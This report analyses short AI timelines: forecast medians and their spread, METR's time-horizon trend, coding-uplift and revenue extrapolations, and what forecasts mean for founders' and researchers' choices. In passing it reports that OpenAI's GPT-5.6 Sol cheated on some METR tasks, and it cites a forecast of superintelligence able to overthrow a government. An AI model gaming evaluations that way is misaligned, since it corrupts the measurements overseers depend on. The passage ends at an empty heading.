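# Short AI timelines: how they shape the decisions of founders and researchers, and how accurate they have been

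## What an AI timeline is, and what is claimed about engineering work

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated milestone. People usually summarize it by the median, the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. Founders and researchers are most interested in engineering milestones, partly because AI has advanced further in software than in most other work and partly because software engineers build AI. In this report, "short timelines" means a median of about five years or less for the automation of most engineering work. As of December 2026, many well-informed people have short timelines, several of them with dates in 2027. Expert panels forecasting a broader milestone still tend to give dates around the middle of the century.

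A founder deciding whether to spend five years on a product assumes some AI timeline, as does a student deciding whether to start a doctorate, even if neither has written down a date. Besides the year a forecaster gives, they need to know how widely the probability is spread around it and exactly what the forecaster expects to happen.

### The spread behind the date

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a fuller timeline than most in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. One of his milestones was "AI R&D parity", the point at which the leading AI company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research and development than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median estimate for this was early 2031, with a 30% chance that it would happen by the end of 2028. A founder who hears only the median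 may plan for several undisturbed years, but one who hears the 30% figure will want a plan that still works if the change comes much earlier.

The probability usually extends further after the central estimate than before it, because AI cannot arrive before today, while a war over chip factories or a hard research problem could delay it by a decade or more. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly publishes such estimates, also expect growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time, so a milestone not reached while growth is fast may take a long time to arrive.

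Because of this lopsidedness, subtracting one median from another can overstate the time expected between two milestones. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is about 3.5 years after his median for AI R&D parity. Yet if parity comes before 2035, he expects a gap of only about 1.75 years, half as long. The medians are further apart because each milestone has some chance of taking very long, and these delays add up, making the second median later.

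A quoted year can also hide a condition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. But that is the median *if* AGI comes before 2100, and the typical expert gave that an 80% chance. Given that it comes, they put 25% on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying through by 0.8 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the plain even-odds date falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (The survey reports medians across people, so the multiplication is only approximate.)

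The short forecasts depend on a different condition. The AI Futures Project's newest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and Greenblatt's mostly leave out aggressive government action. That assumption has become less safe since September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Someone can therefore think a milestone is technically likely in 2027 but expect it later because of a slowdown.

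### Four claims that people run together

Conversations about AI and engineering tend to slide between four claims:

1. AI writes most lines of code.
2. AI finishes day-long tasks alone.
3. A company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.
4. AI outperforms people in all desk work.

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and many people took him to mean that companies would soon need only a tenth of their engineers. In February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he called the share of lines "a very weak criterion" and set out a longer scale. On this scale, AI first writes 90% of the lines, then all of them. It then does 90% of an engineer's whole tasks (setting up computing clusters, testing features, writing memos), then all of today's tasks, and only after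 that does demand for engineers fall by 90%. He expects that last stage to come but gave no date for it.

The claim about day-long tasks means little without a success rate and a kind of task. Researchers express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measured an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Greenblatt, writing about models available in March, thought the 50% horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. The gap is so wide because on such tasks the AI can write its own tests and keep repairing its work until they pass, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. Greenblatt tried this on two projects that he thought would take people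 between 3 and 30 years of labour. The AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on them, with bugs, missing features and poor code. So AI does finish day-long tasks alone when they are easy to check and need no new ideas, but it is much less dependable when the goal is vague.

The third claim concerns what the AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than go back to writing code without AI. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses this milestone for its headline dates. The engineers might still be valuable when it is reached, because the definition requires only that losing them would hurt the company less than losing AI for coding. Greenblatt makes the same distinction between AI R&D parity and full automation, which he defines as the point where firing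 all the humans would slow the work by only about 5%. The Automated Coder milestone also concerns a single company with vast computing power and staff who know the tools very well. A bank with forty-year-old payment software could reach the same point years later.

The newest forecasts include a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as, roughly, an AI that a company would rather use with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers with no AI.

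The claim about all desk work has several competing definitions. Lifland and colleagues use Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Amodei uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center". LEAP's definition of AGI requires somewhat less skill. The system must be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

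### Accepting the first claim and denying the third

In *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), Ege Erdil and two co-founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, expected AI to write the vast majority of lines of code soon and most engineers to keep their jobs for a while anyway. They compare AI to compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into machine instructions. Compilers already produce nearly all machine code, and the profession grew while engineers' daily work changed.

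For example, suppose an engineer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week typing code and the other 28 finding out what customers want, planning features, testing, and coordinating with other teams. An AI that writes every line instantly cuts the week's work to 28 hours. The coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, is then 40/28, or about 1.4x. Even though the AI writes all the code, a company that had to choose between the AI and its engineers would keep the engineers, because without them 28 of every 40 hours of work would go undone.

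According to Amodei, AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic by February 2026. That month, he estimated the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

Erdil and colleagues went further, arguing that once AI handles the code, the rest of an engineer's job is mostly judgement about what to build and coordination with other people. An AI could take over that work only if it could do almost anything a person does at a computer. They concluded that companies might still need people with engineering expertise after AI had taken a large share of other office jobs, which doesn't fit the order of the four claims. The AI Futures Project instead expects AI to automate coding first and the rest of desk work soon after.

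LEAP's panel is another example of how a person can expect AI to do long software tasks many years before AGI. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030, but the same group's date for AGI was two decades later.

### Who expects what in late 2026

Several well-known forecast dates changed in November 2026, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland had published a forecasting model. Even with Kokotajlo's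 settings, the most aggressive in the group, the model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would have so large an effect by November.

Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he gave a much nearer date, which Buntz quotes in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* (2026). Paul Christiano, a veteran AI alignment researcher, gave Patel one of the starkest forecasts of the month in a conversation that Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Erdil did not adopt their views, and gave his own date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November.

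| Who, and when | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | Coding from end to end | Within one or two years | Patel |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | Patel |
| Ryan Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | About 26% by the end of 2028, up from about 15% | Redwood Research |
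| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, on the same condition | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and co-authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and co-authors, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
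| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months | Buntz |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One chance in three within a year | Zvi |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel's debate of 27 November |

These entries differ in date as well as milestone, and the dates matter because forecasts changed so much in one month. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in the spring Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, both thought the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's earlier median for it was around 2030.

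Greenblatt gave his numbers before all this. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) METR's estimate is well above that, so Greenblatt would probably now give a figure higher than 26%.

Amodei made his predictions even earlier, and one of them is nearly due. Anthropic has predicted systems with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner by late 2026 or early 2027, though Amodei told Patel he would not be surprised to be wrong by a year or two. In November Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, relayed METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That makes early 2027 look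 hard to meet. OpenAI has a slightly later target and is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

People who found METR's report convincing still disagree about whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that others were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought a plan that fails if the crucial events come after 2027 is as bad as one that assumes they can't come that early.

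Most of the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and LEAP's must come from disagreement about the pace of progress, because differences in definition can't explain it. The LEAP panel's AGI demands less skill than TED-AI, yet the panel expects it two decades later. The panel's definition also sets a cost limit and requires a product on sale, which might add a few years, as might the fact that the panel answered before METR published. The disagreement with Erdil is smaller than it looks from his median. In the same debate, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would yield systems better than any human expert before 2029.

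### Fast progress against the rest of the job

The case for short timelines rests on the speed of measured progress, and since November the evidence has included more than tests that AI takes in isolation. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by the company's index of benchmark scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the trend. If AI already speeds up the work that improves AI, the gains may compound. Ajeya Cotra calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation on that basis reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report.

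Tests of AI, however, leave out many parts of an engineer's job. Erdil and colleagues explained that a computer can easily check whether new code passes an existing set of tests, but struggles to judge whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether the AI understood a customer who did not quite know what they wanted. Companies cannot train AI for work they cannot grade, or measure how well it does that work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used figures that Google and OpenAI had released about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, AI completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted the figure, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

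Part of that gap arises because benchmark times reflect a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves a factor of three or four. Greenblatt had put the gap between company work and METR's tests at a factor of two or three, so his estimate and Naam's are close. However, Naam thinks the gap is growing, and Greenblatt, in March, did not.

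Naam's figure in minutes and METR's doubling can both be right. A laboratory could move twice as fast with assistants that need attention every quarter of an hour, and METR found that human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic. How much of the doubling is due to AI is harder to say. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to account for much of it. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's contrary reading because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

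The next stage depends a good deal on judgement, which AI researchers call "taste". Taste means knowing, for example, which idea is worth a week of expensive computing, or when a result is not as good as it looks. In their simplest projection, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, which gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Greenblatt, who spent early 2026 trying to hand whole research projects to AI, found that poor taste was the biggest obstacle, and thought AI's taste was improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks.

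## How forecasters arrive at a date for automated coding

Most quantitative forecasts of automated coding extend a trend until it reaches a threshold. The forecaster picks a measure that rises as AI improves, estimates how fast it is rising, and decides what value would mean that AI has taken over the work. The AI Futures Project relied on METR's time horizon for its Automated Coder dates until August 2026. That month, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more trends, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI developer, because they thought the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", which also affect any other forecast that takes a date from METR's chart.

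### From task lengths to a doubling time

METR starts by timing professionals it hires from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and METR asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, an average that one very slow worker cannot distort much. Where METR has no reliable timings, it usually uses expert estimates.

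An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially*, write the curve as

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

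The 50% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR found that an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a founder whose product depends on one two-hour task may find that the agent always completes it or never does.

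METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

Growth has been faster since. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. These estimates each use only two models and are much rougher than METR's fitted line, but they show how much the doubling time depends on the forecaster's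 starting point. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

### Which task length means automation?

METR's chart doesn't show what time horizon would amount to automated coding, so forecasters have to choose one. If a working year is 2,000 hours and the horizon doubles every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it reaches a month of work in May 2027, a year in the summer of 2028 and three years in early 2029. Kokotajlo used to require three years and now requires one, which brings the date forward by about six months on this simple calculation. Nobody has run an experiment to test whether a company would be willing to dismiss its engineers once models reach either horizon.

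Lifland and his co-authors concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Kokotajlo's partial answer is that AI may not need to manage the longest projects at the outset, as long as it improves fast enough that its horizon always exceeds the length of the next task it needs to do. Lifland recounts this argument on an AI Futures Project page but admits that he doesn't fully understand it.

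Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will stay the same. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon in the example reaches a year of work in late 2027, about eight months sooner than with steady doubling. The data are too noisy and cover too few years to show which is right. The AI Futures Project's model ties the horizon to "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) instead of to the calendar, so it can forecast slower progress when spending on data centres slows. But Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and found that only seven had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute.

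### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks leave out other parts of an engineer's job besides work that is hard to grade. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require the agent to conserve a scarce resource, and that none involves coordinating with anyone else. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that too many of them resembled its own staff.

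METR agrees with most of what Witkin writes about the tasks. Its studies found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. METR describes the people it timed as skilled professionals, and thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would take.

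The effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap between tests and real work is stable. If real tasks are always equivalent to test tasks four times as long, AI needs two extra doublings, which take eight months at the current pace. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels, which suggests a fairly steady gap. As evidence that the gap is growing, Naam cites the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, which rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If that continues, the delay will grow every year. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from the kind of work the forecasts are about.

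The date also depends on the success rate required. In a forecast for Redwood Research, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A company can use an agent that succeeds half the time if failures are obvious and do little harm, but for a payment system it would want to go by the 90% horizon.

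### A test that keeps changing

METR has had to replace its tasks as models mastered them. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR (2026) reported that the new estimates mostly fell inside the old confidence intervals. That is reassuring about the individual estimates, but the slope of the trend can still change if the estimates for the newest models rise more than those for older ones.

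Costa found signs of such a shift. Across seven systems measured on both versions, one doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A 5.5-month doubling time would therefore become about 4.6 months with no change in the AI, which is close to the AI Futures Project's revision. Part of the apparent acceleration could come from the switch, although seven systems are too few to estimate this ratio precisely (the 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39), and the newer version may well be the better measure. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay on the same update, took the faster trend as a sign of short timelines, but it also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

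METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as also nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range that spans 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

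In June, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. If horizons double every four months, it takes about a year and a half to go from the lowest figure to the highest.

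In November, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. In one task that called for judgement, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster who needs a single number now has to decide how much weight to give each kind of task.

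### An S-shaped curve through the same points

Exponential growth and the first half of an S-curve look alike. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025. Their curve puts the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. It had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They minimized the error in the horizon itself, which gives the few longest horizons most of the influence, while METR minimized the error in its logarithm.

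That curve's forecast has proved too low. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about three hours on the newer test, so the curve should flatten at roughly six hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11 even when every attempt in which it cheated was counted as a failure.

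The paper's broader argument holds up better. Ge and colleagues treat a model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for its basic training and one for the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. They prove that the product of several S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens, if their inflection points are spread out in time. In their fit, basic training passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning training was due to pass its own in June 2026. On this view, exponential growth continues only if researchers keep finding new techniques.

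METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that fitting an S-curve to data from only its first half is unreliable because tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. That unreliability is a good reason to distrust any particular date for a plateau, but it doesn't make a plateau unlikely. Ge and colleagues themselves call continued exponential growth plausible and offer their curve as a warning against overconfidence.

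### Coding uplift

Of the three methods, the AI Futures Project prefers uplift because its threshold has a clearer meaning. By the time a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, the AI must be multiplying the engineers' output many times over. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the uplift at that point is 20x.

The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the speed that AI adds, because an uplift of 1x means no help at all. If u is today's uplift, U the threshold and D the doubling time in months, then

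months remaining = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2x for August 2026 and a doubling time of five months. The added speed, which is the uplift minus one, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, which puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in about May 2028.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Threshold | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
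|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 2.7 | Mid-2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 4.2 | Early 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. Doubling the doubling time doubles the wait. The starting value matters most when it is small, because going from 1.04x to 1.2x, or from a 4% gain to a 20% gain, takes more than two doublings.

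Every starting value in the table comes from evidence that Kokotajlo considered. The 4x is from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026, and the two lowest values are the ends of a range from a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards. He settled on 2x after weighing these and a private estimate from Greenblatt. Using the survey's value alone would put automated coding in 2027, and using the bottom of METR's range would put it in 2030.

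The doubling time is no more certain. The speedup reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the added speed (the part above 1x) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo raised it to five, partly in deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth. The group argues that even if employees exaggerate, the trend is real unless they are exaggerating more and more. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so they may not be comparable. The calculation is also sensitive to the first figure. If the first survey had found 1.5x, the raw doubling time would have been 2.7 months.

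The Indian Express reports that by October, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that multiple doubles every 3.5 months, it would reach the threshold for the Automated Coder in less than three months, in January 2027. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these ratings very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

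METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured uplift more carefully, by randomly assigning participants one of two Anthropic models and giving them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models with each other, whereas the formula needs the uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as they were without AI, the added speed rose almost sixfold between the two models, but if it made them three times as fast, the added speed only slightly more than doubled.

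The formula also assumes that no part of the job will stay hard to automate for long. At 20x uplift, an engineer's 40-hour week of work takes two hours. If four of the 40 hours go on work that AI cannot speed up, uplift can never exceed 10x and the trend will flatten before it reaches the threshold. The group's full model rules this out by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, because the group considers it unrealistic that humans would stay better at some of them forever. That seems reasonable for the long run, but it does little to show whether AI will be able to do the last few hours of work in 2028 or 2035.

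### Revenue

The revenue method uses AI revenue to forecast when coding will be automated. The AI Futures Project measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The project then fits an exponential curve relating that score to the leading AI developer's annualized revenue. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, then extrapolate these trends to estimate when revenue will reach that level.

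Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, and customers are unlikely to keep paying for systems that only do well on tests. But customers also pay for uses other than coding, and a developer's revenue can rise without any change in its models if it devotes more of its chips to serving customers or changes its margins. The group expects revenue growth to slow, and its median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year, well below Anthropic's recent tenfold growth.

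The threshold is again a guess, since nobody has seen how much revenue an Automated Coder brings in. At those growth rates, a guess that is ten times too low makes the forecast date 14 to 17 months too early. Fast growth limits this error, which would be larger if revenue grew more slowly.

### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. The agreement is some evidence for the date, since carelessly chosen inputs could easily have produced dates years apart.

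But the methods are only partly independent. In the full model, each one only helps to set how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The same assumptions about computing power, research staff and AI's help with research then determine when AI becomes that capable, so if those assumptions are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The same people also chose the inputs for every method, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his inputs. The group acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

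Modelling choices have moved the date by years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before full automation. Forecasters also adjust the model's results. With Halstead's inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland also adjusted his forecast later in August to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

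In November, Lifland and colleagues had to explain METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. They calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they consider a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the simulated futures where this had happened by November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Extending the trend in employees' own estimates of how much AI sped them up gave mid-2028 instead.

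The February date deserves less trust than the method's sophistication suggests. It comes from simulations that the model's authors had thought improbable. They had not worked out why the model was wrong, and called their analysis of that question highly preliminary. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. Zvi noted in his response to the update that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move the date dramatically.

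Better data would narrow these ranges, but some disagreement might remain. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training in the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Few forecasts in the field are old enough to check against events, so outsiders can't easily tell whose judgement to prefer. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, built the same model and studied the same trends, but gave different dates for an Automated Coder. Lifland guessed that the biggest reason, apart from the model's inputs, was intuition. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland felt that progress was slower.

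## How an expected date changes the value of a choice

In the spring, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the arrival of the Automated Coder differed by two years. A gap of that size matters a great deal to someone who must work for five years before earning anything, but hardly at all to someone whose project will pay for itself in six months.

### Income that stops at automation

Suppose a person earns c a year until AI automates the work, and nothing afterwards. Suppose also that the hazard rate h, the chance per year that automation arrives given that it hasn't arrived yet, stays constant. The chance that the income survives for t years is then e^(−ht). Money that comes in t years is also worth less than money today, by a factor of e^(−rt) if the discount rate is r. Adding up all the future payments gives

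value = c / (r + h)

The risk of automation has the same effect as a higher discount rate. *Valuation of Mortality Risk via the Instantaneous Sharpe Ratio* (2008) treats a life annuity the same way, adding the death rate to the interest rate.

The hazard rate h is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the median number of years until automation. A three-year median (late 2029) gives h ≈ 0.23, which means a 21% chance of automation in any one year. A fourteen-year median, which matches Erdil's date of 2040 for full automation, gives h ≈ 0.05. The table uses a discount rate of 5%.

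| Median | Chance of reaching year five | Income that ends at automation | Same income, but starting in year five | Income that halves at automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 32% | 3.6c | 0.9c | 11.8c |
| 14 years | 78% | 10c | 6.1c | 15c |
| Never | 100% | 20c | 15.6c | 20c |

Switching from the longer median to the shorter one removes almost two-thirds of the value of an income that has already begun, and six-sevenths of the value of one that starts in five years. But if automation halves the income instead of ending it, the loss is about a fifth. So a person's guess about what happens after the milestone can matter more than the date. Someone who agrees with Erdil and colleagues that companies will need engineers long after AI writes the code should not assume that an engineer's salary will end when the Automated Coder arrives.

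The constant hazard rate is a simplification that nobody's actual forecast matches. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) works out the case where the rate is constant but unknown. In the simplest version, which *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) also treats, a three-year median gives a chance of 3/(3 + t) that automation has not come after t years. That is 23% at ten years, against 10% with a known rate, and the income is worth 5.1c instead of 3.6c. The median is the same in both cases, so the extra value comes entirely from the higher chance of late dates. If three years pass without automation, the median remaining wait in this model grows to six years, because the delay is evidence that the rate is low.

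Published forecasts have long tails. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord described the forecast Kokotajlo then held for when AI would at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to dates beyond 2050. A constant hazard rate with the same median would leave a 10% chance for dates beyond about 2039.

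Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038, and he used his forecast to consider whether to write another book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time at 20%, so the project kept 80% of its expected value. He had once thought there was no time for a book and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, in which case a 20% loss doesn't change the ranking. He guessed that if an option that takes five to ten years to produce results looked best before considering AI, it would still be best about half the time afterwards.

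### What gains value instead

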